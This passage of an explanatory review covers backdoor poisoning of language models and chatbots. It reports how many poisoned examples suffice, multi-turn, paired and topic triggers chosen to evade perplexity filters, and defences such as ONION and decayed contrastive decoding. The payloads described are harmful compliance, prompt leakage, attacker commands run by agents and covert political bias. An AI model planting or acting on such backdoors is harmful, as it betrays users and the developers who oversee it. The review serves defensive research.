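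A hundred times more clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples that Llama needed. Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to the results, in which $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks quickly towards zero and $n$ stops mattering. Under this equation, the attack succeeds half the time with about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (1.7%) and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.02%). These figures are rough, because the equation's predicted success rate can't go above 86%, while one of the Llama models complied with 96% of triggered requests. Souly and colleagues also warn that other equations could fit about as well.

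GPT-3.5-turbo followed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. The reason is hard to establish because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. In a version of the experiment with the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate and the order of the training data, neither of which is controlled by an attacker who only supplies data. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and raising it sixteenfold cut the number that GPT-3.5-turbo needed from 90 to 20. The attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were scattered through the data. When they all came first, later training on clean data weakened the backdoor and, after 100,000 examples, had almost completely removed it. When they all came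 last, the attack could still succeed with 100 poisoned examples, but not if the learning rate had shrunk by then, as it does in many training runs.

Souly and colleagues checked normal behaviour most closely in one Llama model, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. It refused every dangerous request without the trigger. With a similar-looking but wrong trigger, it refused 93%, a false activation rate of 7%.

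The poison's effect on the model's general abilities is harder to judge. On 100 easy science questions, the original Llama got 95% right, the poisoned model 75%, and a model given the same kind of fine-tuning without poison 50%. Part of the drop came from models explaining an answer instead of giving the required letter. The poisoned model also refused 39% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, against 29% for the clean fine-tuned model and 6% for the original. An owner might notice these changes, but most of them would have happened without the poison.

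### Why the share can matter so little

Training adds up a score over all the examples, but 250 poisoned documents can still affect a model trained on hundreds of millions. The model can improve its score on those 250 by learning what follows the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, it can do this without worsening its score on any other document, and adding more clean text doesn't change that because the new text contains no counterexamples.

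When the trigger is a common word, the poisoned share of the training data matters, because clean conversations also contain the word. Suppose a word appears in one of every 1,000 clean conversations, always followed by a polite reply, and an attacker adds 250 examples in which a toxic reply follows it. Among 10,000 clean conversations, the word has 10 polite replies, so 96% of its appearances lead to toxic replies. Among a million, it has 1,000 polite replies, and the figure drops to 20%. To keep it at 96%, the attacker would need about 25,000 toxic replies.

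Clean training data can also weaken a backdoor even if it doesn't contain the trigger, because every update changes parameters that the backdoor uses. The German-switching backdoor in Pythia faded slowly this way. But larger models usually learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the longer stretches of clean text between poisoned documents. The counting argument explains the results of Souly and colleagues, but they didn't test it, because they didn't vary how common the trigger was in clean data.

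### Abuse may need far more

None of these experiments involved training a model to be abusive. They also don't show how many examples it takes to teach a condition that spans several messages, because the triggers were fixed strings and the chat models learned from single question-and-answer pairs. According to Anthropic's summary, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

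Weeks and colleagues' attacks on chatbots give a rough idea of how much the payload can matter. At their lowest injection rate, each training set contained about 240 toxic replies, close to the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish, but with varied insults the trigger had almost no effect on BART. Even about 7,200 such replies left BlenderBot nearly always polite. The two studies trained their models very differently, so the comparison is loose, but it is enough to rule out 250 as a general figure for backdoors. Weeks and colleagues also kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results can't show whether the count or the share of poisoned examples matters more for abuse.

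### Whether poison written as chats survives chat training

A backdoor planted during pretraining still has to survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a year before Souly and colleagues. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poison was invented chats between a user and an assistant, in layouts different from the one the developers would use later. They then trained the models on clean chat data in two rounds, first on good replies and then on comparisons between better and worse ones.

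The outcome depended on the payload:

- Gibberish survived, in up to 100% of triggered conversations. It also survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens.
- Repeating the user's private prompt survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten attack did on clean models.
- False beliefs and product preferences, planted without a trigger, survived too.
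- Harmful compliance did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the replies, often into incoherent text, but a safety classifier found them no more harmful than a clean model's.

The chat training included examples of safe replies to dangerous requests, which directly oppose the last payload. It included no comparable examples to counter random characters after an unknown string. Chat training would probably counter abuse in a similar way, though Zhang, Rando and colleagues didn't test this. They also suggest their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer in the first place.

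Souly and colleagues got a similar result in a small simulation. As a stand-in for safety training, they trained their backdoored models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo.

More recent work suggests that chats are a poor format for pretraining poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They compared invented chats with plain documents that state the rule as a fact, using a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.1% poison, and tested the model after clean chat and agent training. With a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths, the plain documents led to the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the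 chats did so on 3.2%. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 10.5% and zero.

Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 plain documents with the rare string, or 0.0005% of the data. In a single run, the command appeared for 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to trigger gibberish, and the effect was much stronger, but they measured it before any chat training.

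### Rates in the dialogue experiments as counts

Most experiments on dialogue report only a poisoning rate. Converting the rates into counts shows how different two attacks "at 5%" can be.

| Experiment | Training set | Rate | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, trigger in the chatbot's own reply | 1,000 examples | 5%, 10%, 20% | 50, 100, 200, plus as many matched refusals |
| *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* | about 100,000 conversations | 5%, 10%, 20% | about 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, plus a similar number with half the trigger |
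| *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* | poisoned and clean conversations | given as a count | 2,000 conversations for each attack |
| Weeks and colleagues | 24,000 conversations | 1% to 40% | 240 to 9,600 conversations with at least one toxic message |

The units in the last column differ. A poisoned conversation in the last row usually contains two toxic messages, while one in the first row contains a single harmful answer. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* reports a trigger that works at a poisoning rate below 0.6%, but that rate is measured over rounds of dialogue. If every conversation had ten rounds and each poisoned conversation had one poisoned round, poisoning 0.6% of rounds would affect 6% of conversations.

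None of the small counts is a proven minimum. Fifty is the smallest number in the first row because the researchers tested nothing lower. Souly and colleagues did find a count that failed, but they tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, and their fine-tuning results show how far changing the learning rate can move the threshold.

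## Trigger words spread over several turns

Souly and colleagues used fixed strings inside one message as triggers. But a chatbot reads the whole conversation so far, so an attacker can also spread a trigger over several messages. Two groups tested this in 2024. Chen, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, put one everyday chat expression into every user message. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, put two different triggers in two messages and tried to make the payload appear only when both were present. Both groups count a user's message and the chatbot's answer as one turn.

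### Why everyday expressions stand out less

Many earlier attacks used a rare, meaningless string as the trigger, which a filter can find by measuring perplexity. For a text $W$ of $N$ words, perplexity is

$$P(W)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)^{-1/N}$$

where $p(\ldots)$ is the probability that a language model gives to each word after the words before it. Suppose a message has ten words with a probability of 0.1 each, so its perplexity is 10. If an attacker adds an interjection with a probability of 0.01 and nothing else changes, the perplexity rises to about 12. A meaningless string with a probability of one in a million raises it to about 28.

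The effect is smaller in longer texts. In a conversation of 100 such words, the same meaningless string raises the perplexity only from 10 to about 11. Chen and colleagues also found that conversations with triggers resembled clean conversations much more closely than single sentences with triggers resembled clean sentences.

The triggers were interjections such as "haha" and "oho", and punctuation such as "??". The researchers took candidates from a slang dictionary and real dialogues, then used GPT-2, an older language model, to look for ones that read naturally but were still easy to associate with the toxic replies. Candidates worked best at the end of a message, just before the reply.

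A trigger also has to be distinctive enough for the model to learn. Chen and colleagues think tokenisation helps, because a model splits less common words into pieces, and the sequence of pieces is unusual even when the word looks familiar. Their training data probably helped too. Written laughter is probably rare in DailyDialog, a set of conversations for English learners that Weeks and colleagues also used for BART. In real chats, "haha" would be common and therefore harder to plant as a trigger.

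### One trigger, or one in every message

Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the attack. In the single-turn version, one user message near the end of a training conversation contains the trigger, and the payload replaces the next reply. In the multi-turn version, every user message ends with the trigger, and the payload is the last reply.

The main target was DialoGPT, a chatbot with 347 million parameters. It was fine-tuned for three passes with 2% of the conversations poisoned, which is about 260 conversations if the training data was all of DailyDialog. With six interjections as triggers, the single-turn attack succeeded 97.4% of the time on average and the multi-turn attack 99.5%. With six punctuation triggers, the averages were 83.0% and 99.0%. The punctuation trigger that was weakest in the single-turn attack, at 57.5%, reached 99.8% in the multi-turn attack.

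The multi-turn attack also worked on other models. With 2% poisoned data, it succeeded at least 96% of the time on DialoGPT and on small versions of GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), OPT (350 million) and LLaMA (160 million). With 1% poisoned data, it did nearly twice as well as the single-turn attack on DialoGPT. At 0.5%, or about 65 conversations, the highest success rate was only 25%.

Part of the multi-turn advantage may come from the scoring. Chen and colleagues counted a test conversation as a success if any reply in it contained the payload. If five user messages contain the trigger, the payload has five chances to appear. A model with an independent 60% chance of producing it after each of those messages would score 99%.

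The payload was also easy to learn because it was one fixed sentence, which invited the user to visit a spam link. An attack succeeded if the model produced this sentence word for word. Two alternatives, which praised a car brand and a conference, worked about as well. None of these payloads was toxic, and Weeks and colleagues' results with BlenderBot suggest that varied abuse would be much harder to plant than a single repeated sentence.

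### System prompts and misfires

Chen and colleagues spread the trigger over several messages partly because an earlier attack, which linked one trigger in one sentence to a fixed output, was unreliable. When they tested it on GPT-2 with a system prompt at the start of the conversation, the model often failed to produce the output when the trigger was present and often produced it when the trigger was absent.

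They attribute this to the change in context. Fine-tuning had taught the model to connect an isolated sentence with the payload, but in use its input also included a developer's instructions that the attacker had never seen. They reason that repeating the trigger in every message makes the model depend less on any one copy.

A simpler explanation for some of the misfires may be that the backdoor was responding to its trigger in the system prompt. The trigger in that test was a full stop, and system prompts usually contain full stops, including the example Chen and colleagues give.

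The paper gives no false activation rate for its own attack. The poisoned versions of DialoGPT had perplexities between 4.0 and 4.2, about the same as the clean model's 4.07. This indicates that the poisoned models still handled ordinary conversation, but an average could hide an occasional spam link. The tests also used the first sentence of each conversation as the system prompt, which is much less demanding than the long instructions in a commercial product.

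Measuring false activation is more important when the triggers are everyday words, because people type them all the time. A customer who wrote "haha" once could set off the single-turn backdoor. Few people end every message with the same interjection, so the multi-turn version should be safer for the attacker, but only if the model turns toxic after the full repetition and not before. The training data didn't teach it this distinction, since no example had the trigger in only some messages and ended with a normal reply.

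Another test varied the number of triggers in the poisoned conversations. When only the first one or two user messages contained a trigger, and five to seven messages separated the last trigger from the payload, the attack still succeeded in 60% to 70% of tests that had the trigger in every message. A model can evidently learn from one or two copies of the trigger, even when they appear several messages before the payload.

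### Two triggers that work only together

Tong and colleagues did try to make the model wait. They borrowed the idea from secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method divides a secret into $n$ pieces so that anyone with $k$ of them can recover it, but $k-1$ pieces reveal nothing about it.

With two pieces, both of them necessary, the method amounts to drawing a straight line:

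$$f(x)=s+ax$$

A line with a random slope $a$ crosses the vertical axis at height $s$, which is the secret. Suppose $s$ is 5 and $a$ is 2. One person receives the point (1, 7) and another receives (2, 9). A line through (1, 7) can cross the axis at any height, so the first person learns nothing about $s$. The two points together determine the line, which crosses the axis at 5.

In the chatbot, the payload corresponds to the secret and the two triggers correspond to its pieces, so either trigger alone should do nothing. Secret sharing guarantees this mathematically, but a neural network has to learn it from examples and may learn it badly.

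The model learns not to react to a single trigger from near-miss examples that contain one trigger and an unchanged reply. Tong and colleagues call these *half triggers*. The stated poisoning rate doesn't count these examples, so at a stated rate of 5%, the attacker altered about 10% of the data.

Earlier attacks combined triggers within a single text. *SOS*, a 2021 attack on text classifiers, requires all of its trigger words to appear in the input. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes triggers in different parts of one prompt, with "negative" samples that contain only some of them. Longer combinations need more of these samples, because $n$ triggers have $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations, which is two for two triggers and 30 for five.

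The payload was a fixed refusal, which Tong and colleagues call toxic although it contains no abuse. They counted a reply as a success if another language model rated it similar enough to that refusal, so differently worded refusals could also count.

### Partial triggers on Mistral and Llama

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on about 100,000 conversations. They tried three kinds of trigger pair: rare letter strings, two first names placed before the user's messages as in a transcript, and strings found by an automatic search. In training, the triggers always appeared in the first two user messages, and the refusal was the second reply.

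The table gives the percentage of test conversations that ended in the refusal. The last column is 100 minus the published accuracy on clean conversations.

| Model and trigger pair | Poisoning rate | Both triggers | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, rare strings | 5% | 99.05 | 3.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Mistral, names | 5% | 97.58 | 10.99 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, searched strings | 5% | 93.94 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
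| Llama, rare strings | 5% | 74.98 | 38.32 | 37.75 | 35.53 |
| Llama, rare strings | 20% | 99.74 | 16.70 | 8.23 | 3.85 |
| Llama, names | 5% | 62.86 | 11.85 | 36.62 | 8.39 |
| Llama, names | 20% | 89.70 | 42.13 | 9.44 | 6.62 |
| Llama, searched strings | 5% | 64.76 | 44.03 | 3.64 | 0.04 |

Mistral learned the combination well. With rare strings at 5%, it almost always refused when both were present and hardly ever when only one was. Its highest rate with a partial trigger was 10.99%, for the first name alone, although every such rate for Mistral is described in the paper's text as below 10%.

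Llama refused much more often when only one trigger was present. With rare strings at 5%, it refused in about 38% of conversations with one trigger, but also in about 36% of conversations with neither (last column). One trigger therefore made almost no difference, because the model had started to refuse ordinary requests. With searched strings, it almost never refused without a trigger, but the first string alone set off the refusal 44.03% of the time, so the model had learned to react to half of the combination.

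More poisoned data made the attack on Llama more successful when the triggers were rare strings, but not consistently with other triggers. The first name alone caused a refusal in 11.85% of conversations at a poisoning rate of 5% and in 42.13% at 20%. On Mistral, more poisoned data could weaken the attack. With names as triggers, the success rate fell from 97.58% at 5% to 85.11% at 20%. Tong and colleagues suggest that the additional half triggers may have made the model less sensitive to the full pair.

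They also suggest that smaller models learn backdoors more easily, but Mistral has 7 billion parameters and Llama 8 billion, so size doesn't convincingly explain such a large difference. The two models differ in many other ways.

The Llama results suggest that a combination of triggers is harder to learn than a single phrase. Souly and colleagues needed only about 20 poisoned examples to make a related Llama model comply with dangerous requests half the time. Here, about 5,000 fully poisoned conversations and a similar number with only one of the two triggers left a backdoor that misfired constantly. The payloads and training methods were different, so this comparison can't show how much harder a second trigger makes the backdoor to learn.

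### Swapped, delayed and repeated triggers

Tong and colleagues then rearranged the triggers in tests on Mistral, without retraining it. When they swapped the two triggers, the attack usually worked about as well as before. With names as triggers and a poisoning rate of 5%, it succeeded 98.44% of the time. With rare strings, the success rate fell more, from 99.05% to 69.78%.

Moving the second trigger from the second user message to the third lowered the attack's success rate further, to 65–68% with rare strings and 51–60% with names. With searched strings, success ranged from 11.77% to 75.58%, depending on the poisoning rate.

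The paper describes the learned combination as independent of the triggers' position. The swapped tests mostly support this, but the delayed tests don't. The paper attributes the weaker results to the model starting to forget earlier messages. But every poisoned training conversation had the refusal as the second reply, so the model may also have learned to expect it there. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the turn number, either alone or together with a condition on the user's message. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the position of the refusal in the training data.

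In another test, the first trigger appeared in both messages and the second was missing. With names, this caused a refusal in less than 0.3% of conversations, so the model had learned to require two different names. With rare strings, the refusal rate was about 20% at the two lower poisoning rates and 73.77% at the highest. With searched strings, it was 73.94% at a poisoning rate of 10%. Here the model seems to have learned something closer to "two odd strings" than to the particular pair. The half-trigger examples had each contained only one odd string, so they didn't prevent this.

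For natural words, however, the results make a more realistic attack plausible. In the paper's first version, Tong and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers normally when a user mentions either of two rival politicians but favours one of them when both come up. They didn't train such a model. The two names in their experiments always stood in the same place before a message, whereas a politician's name would appear in many kinds of sentence, and in clean conversations too.

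### Defences that examine one word at a time

Tong and colleagues tested two defences that researchers had developed for text classifiers. In the first, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, remove improbable words from a text before the model reads it. They use GPT-2 to compute a suspicion score for each word:

$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

Here $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without word $i$. In the ten-word example above, the interjection would score about 2 and the meaningless string about 18. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold. The defender sets this threshold as low as possible without hurting the model's accuracy on clean text. On text classifiers, ONION cut attack success by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy by about one point.

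The second defence is Backdoor Keyword Identification, or BKI, from Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*. It looks for words with an unusually large influence on the model. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, after each one. One part of the BKI score is the largest change that a word causes in any of these numbers:

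$$f_1(w_i)=\lVert h_i-h_{i-1}\rVert_\infty$$

Another part of the score measures how much the final hidden state changes when the defender edits the text. Chen and Dai collect the highest-scoring words from each training example and pick out those that are frequent, influential and tied to one label. They then delete the examples containing those words and retrain the model. In their tests, the deletion step removed at least 91% of the poisoned examples.

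Tong and colleagues found it too slow to clean the training data with either defence. Both need a separate pass through a model for every word, which would have taken about six times as long as the fine-tuning. They applied the defences to the test conversations instead, so the results don't show how well a defender with more computing power could clean the dataset beforehand.

The table gives the attack success rates that remained under each defence at a poisoning rate of 5%, including the paper's own defence, decayed contrastive decoding.

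| Model and trigger pair | No defence | ONION | BKI | Decayed contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, rare strings | 99.05 | 1.73 | 98.96 | 14.37 |
| Mistral, names | 97.58 | 54.55 | 98.61 | 12.47 |
| Mistral, searched strings | 93.94 | 11.77 | 93.85 | 0.35 |
| Llama, rare strings | 74.98 | 70.82 | 74.55 | 17.06 |
| Llama, names | 62.86 | 54.55 | 62.94 | 5.37 |
| Llama, searched strings | 64.76 | 31.08 | 63.55 | 13.16 |

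ONION nearly eliminated the attack that used rare strings as triggers on Mistral but only about halved the effect of the one that used names. A name and a colon before a message look like part of an ordinary transcript, so deleting them does little to lower the perplexity.

Requiring two triggers gives ONION an advantage, because deleting either one should disable the backdoor. Qi and colleagues found that ONION caught about 76% of the trigger words in poisoned film reviews. At that rate, a single trigger would survive 24% of the time, but both triggers in a pair would survive only about 6% of the time if ONION caught them independently. Under the same assumption, ONION would have had to delete each name only about a quarter of the time to produce the result for Mistral in the table.

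In a later test on classifiers, *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) also found that ONION worked fairly well against combinations. With ONION in place, composite backdoors had success rates of 25.75% to 49.63% on news articles, while two other attacks on the same articles stayed above 98%.

BKI had almost no effect in any test. Tong and colleagues explain that neither trigger has much influence alone, so a search for single influential words misses both. This is true if the defence scores a message without including the other trigger. But when both triggers are present, deleting either should turn a refusal into a normal answer, so each is very influential. BKI may have missed this because it measures changes in the model's internal activity instead of changes in its reply, or because of how the researchers adapted it to conversations.

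Chen and colleagues tested a defence that deletes each word in turn and looks for the deletion that most changes the chatbot's reply. Another version looks for the largest change in the perplexity of the user's text. Even when the defence had to flag a word in every conversation, it identified the trigger at most 5.95% of the time. That is poor, even though a perfect detector would apparently have scored only 50%, because half of the conversations were clean.

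The defence did just as badly against a single trigger as against a trigger in every message, so the copies left in place after one is deleted can't fully explain its failure. A likely reason is that a chatbot can answer the same message in many ways, so deleting a harmless word may change the reply as much as deleting the trigger does. Deleting a harmless word is much less likely to change a classifier's label.

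### Decayed contrastive decoding

Tong and colleagues developed a defence that uses predictions from inside the model to change how the model chooses each token of its reply, without looking for the trigger.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output determines the next token. The same calculation can turn an earlier layer's output into a set of token probabilities, which is a sort of provisional prediction. Let $q_N$ be the probabilities from the last layer and $q_j$ those from layer $j$. At each step, the defence picks one layer, $M$, from the last eight:

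$$M=\arg\max_j\ \mathrm{JSD}(q_N\,\Vert\,q_j)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The chosen layer is therefore the one whose prediction differs most from the final prediction. Tong and colleagues picked it because they suspected that backdoors cause abrupt changes between layers.

The defence then gives each possible token $x$ a new probability, in proportion to this score:

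$$\text{score}(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)\,E(t)} & \text{if } q_N(x)\ge E(t)\,\max_w q_M(w)\\[2ex]0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$E(t)$ shrinks exponentially with the position $t$ in the reply. The condition on the right discards tokens whose probability in the last layer is too low. Among the remaining tokens, the ratio lowers the probability of those that already had a high probability in layer $M$.

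Suppose the last layer gives a probability of 0.6 to the first token of the refusal and 0.3 to the first token of a helpful answer, while layer $M$ gives them 0.8 and 0.05. With $E(t)$ at about 0.37, both tokens pass the condition. Leaving out $E(t)$, dividing the last layer's probabilities by layer $M$'s gives 0.75 for the refusal and 6 for the helpful answer, so the refusal's probability drops from 60% to about 11%. Once the reply has begun helpfully, the model tends to continue that way.

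The method depends on layer $M$ predicting the refusal more strongly than the last layer does. If layer $M$ had given 0.1 to the refusal and 0.5 to the helpful answer, the ratios would be 6 and 0.6, and the defence would raise the refusal's probability to about 91%. Tong and colleagues recognise part of this problem and avoid the shallower layers, where the backdoor's output may not have formed yet.

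The decay was added because the first version made ordinary answers worse. It was meant to weaken the contrast as a reply goes on, but the published formula doesn't do this. At any one position, $E(t)$ has the same value for every token, so it cancels out when the scores become probabilities. It affects only the condition for discarding tokens, which becomes looser as the reply goes on. Later in the reply, a token with a very low probability at the last layer can even get the highest score if layer $M$ gives it a still lower probability. A score of $\log q_N(x)-E(t)\log q_M(x)$ would make the contrast fade as intended, and the experiments may have used something closer to that.

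Decayed contrastive decoding reduced attack success to between 0.35% and 31.52% across both models and all poisoning rates. It did much better than ONION against names. On Llama with names at a poisoning rate of 20%, for example, it cut attack success from 89.70% to 2.94%, while ONION cut it to 51.34%. ONION did better against rare strings on Mistral, where it kept attack success below 2% at every poisoning rate, compared with 10% to 30% for decayed contrastive decoding.

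The method adds little computing time, since the model calculates its intermediate layers anyway, but it requires access to those layers. Tong and colleagues measured the loss in quality by having GPT-4 grade answers to a standard set of two-turn questions. They call the loss slight and report that the defended Llama model scored within one point of a Mistral model on a ten-point scale. That comparison involves two different chatbots, so it is a poor measure of how much the defence lowers the quality of either.

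The quality test also used only clean conversations. In conversations with both triggers, any reply that differed enough from the fixed refusal counted as a success for the defence, even if it was incoherent. The tests did not check whether the defended chatbots still refused dangerous requests. They might refuse them less often if the method suppresses refusals in general.

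## Two topics that must meet in one conversation

Tong and colleagues used fixed strings and names as triggers, so anyone who knew them could search a dataset for them. A topic is harder to search for because it has no fixed wording. A user can bring up banking by asking about a loan, a lost card or a branch's opening hours, and none of those messages looks odd. In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Wenkai Yang, Yunzhuo Hao and Yankai Lin planted a backdoor whose trigger is a pair of topics in different turns, where a turn is a user's message and the reply to it. The chatbot answers a dangerous question about the second topic only if the first topic has already come up.

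### A topic as a trigger

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, had already used a single topic as a trigger. Their attack makes a model $M$ respond as if someone had added a hidden instruction $p$ to every message $x$ on the chosen topic:

$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x \text{ with } p \text{ added} & \text{if } x\in T\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

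$T$ is the set of all messages on the topic. Nobody can list them all, so the model has to infer the set from varied examples. The poisoned examples contain only ordinary questions and the replies that the hidden instruction would produce. The instruction itself never appears in the training data.

In one test, the hidden instruction was to be subtly negative about Joe Biden, and the target was Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters and 52,000 training examples. With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, the share of negative replies to questions about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Ten times as many poisoned examples raised it only to 44.5%, probably because some test questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, which leaves little room for a negative answer.

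The backdoor had little effect on replies about other politicians. With 44.5% of replies about Biden negative, the share rose only from zero to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. A similar backdoor against OpenAI affected replies about a rival company slightly more. It raised the share of negative replies by 66 percentage points for OpenAI and by about 5 for DeepMind.

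Yan and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text about the topic, which Souly and colleagues had not done for their triggers. They kept the number of poisoned examples about Biden at about 260 and added clean ones. With none added, 44.5% of replies were negative, compared with 21.5% with 260 added and 13.0% with 520. The original data had seven examples that mentioned Biden, so the poisoned share of all examples about him was about 97%, 49% and 33%. Negative replies fell roughly in proportion to that share, as the counting argument for common trigger words predicts.

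### What the extra turns add

Yang, Hao and Lin argue that conversations give an attacker more conditions to choose from. In turn $i$, a chatbot reads the user's messages $x$ and its own earlier replies $y$:

$$h_i=(x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_{i-1},y_{i-1},x_i)$$

The set of all possible inputs contains every combination of one possible message from each turn, known as the Cartesian product. If we sort users' messages into ten topics, three messages have $10^3$, or 1,000, possible sequences of topics. An attacker can tie the payload to any of these sequences, choosing which topics matter, in what order and in which turns. Yang, Hao and Lin leave out the chatbot's replies because an attacker can't write them directly, though Zhang and colleagues later put a trigger in those replies.

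For two topics, we can write the condition as

$$g(h_i)=B(x_i)\cdot\max_{j<i}A(x_j)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a message about the first topic and 0 for any other, and $B$ does the same for the second topic. The result is 1 only if the newest message is about the second topic and at least one earlier message was about the first. The combined trigger in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* has the same form, with the number of the turn in place of the earlier topic.

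Yang, Hao and Lin conclude that chat models are more vulnerable than models that answer single instructions. Their argument shows only that an attacker can specify more conditions, which a model still has to learn. When Tong and colleagues reversed the order of their two triggers, the attack usually still worked, so the model had largely ignored the order. Yang, Hao and Lin didn't test a reversed order.

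In a separate experiment, the researchers put a banking question and a robbery question into one instruction, and the attack succeeded 80% of the time on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 81% on one with 7 billion. The advantage of separate turns is that each message stays natural. Adding the banking question changed the meaning of the robbery question considerably, with a similarity score of 0.63 on a scale where 1 means no change. In a conversation, the attacker can leave the robbery question as it is.

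### What each part of the training data teaches

Yang, Hao and Lin built two kinds of backdoor. In the first, both topics, robbery and drugs, are harmful. The chatbot is meant to refuse a dangerous question about one and then answer a dangerous question about the other. In the second, the user asks ordinary questions about banking, gets help, and then asks a dangerous question about robbery.

Each training set had about 24,000 conversations:

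| Part | Number | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Both topics, with a harmful final answer | 2,000 | To answer the dangerous question once both topics have come up |
| One harmful topic, with a safe reply | 2,000 | To keep refusing when only part of the trigger is present |
| Other dangerous questions, with refusals | 10,000 | To pass a buyer's general safety check |
| Ordinary helpful chats | 10,000 | To remain a useful chatbot |

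About 8% of the conversations are fully poisoned. The 2,000 single-topic conversations are near-miss examples, which train the model to reply normally when only one of the topics has appeared. The poisoned conversations also partly serve this purpose, because the reply to the first topic in each is normal.

These near misses may not be enough to teach the intended condition. A model meant to answer robbery questions only after a banking question should also be trained on conversations where a robbery question follows some other harmless topic, such as cooking, and is refused. Otherwise it could learn to answer any robbery question that comes late in a conversation. In the version with two harmful topics, it could learn to refuse the first dangerous question and answer the next one, whatever the topics. Some of the general refusals may have come after unrelated messages, which would help,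 but Yang, Hao and Lin describe no examples chosen for this purpose and report no test that replaces the first topic with another.

Other studies give reasons to run that test. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also drew harmful replies from backdoored models. One of the test models that Haselhorst and colleagues built quotes the villain of the Harry Potter books when a user writes obsessively about the series. On their detection measure, calm messages about Harry Potter scored 6.09 standard deviations above ordinary messages, and obsessive messages about other fiction scored 5.01 above. These scores suggest that the boundary a model learns around such a trigger is gradual, though they don't show that the model produced the quotes in response to these messages.

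### How often the two topics worked

The 2024 preprint covers TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion). The version published in 2025 adds Llama-3.1 (8 billion). For comparison, Yang, Hao and Lin trained a clean copy of each model on the same data without the poisoned conversations. The table gives percentages of test conversations.

| Topics and model | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, backdoored model | Refusals with one topic, backdoored model |
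|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmful, TinyLlama | 18 | 76 | 92 |
| Two harmful, Vicuna | 12 | 94 | 96 |
| Two harmful, Llama-3.1 | 4 | 89 | 93 |
| Harmless then harmful, TinyLlama | 8 | 86 | 88 |
| Harmless then harmful, Vicuna | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| Harmless then harmful, Llama-3.1 | 7 | 90 | 92 |

All three models learned the pair. A conversation counted as a success only if the model gave a safe reply on the first topic and a harmful one on the second, so a model that answered every dangerous question would have scored zero on the pairs of harmful topics. The backdoored models also refused 91% to 98% of dangerous questions on other topics, and their average helpfulness rating fell by less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

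TinyLlama's clean copy refused 95% of dangerous questions when only one topic came up, but 18% of its two-topic conversations still counted as successful attacks. The poisoned examples therefore account for about 58 percentage points of the poisoned model's 76% attack success rate.

When only one topic was present, the backdoored models failed to refuse 4% to 12% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the clean models. The largest increase was for TinyLlama with banking and robbery, from 5% to 12%. Each of these figures comes from only 100 test conversations, so even that increase could be due to chance. The tests rule out a backdoor that usually fires on one topic alone, as the worst of Tong and colleagues' word pairs did on Llama-3.

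### What the judge counted as toxic

The payload is compliance with harmful requests, not abuse of the user. GPT-4 judged each reply, using instructions that defined an unsafe reply as one that directly answers the malicious question. It wasn't asked about insults, threats or hostility towards the user. One published answer to a question about stealing from a cashier politely describes ordinary shoplifting, which suggests that a reply could count as a success without giving a criminal much help.

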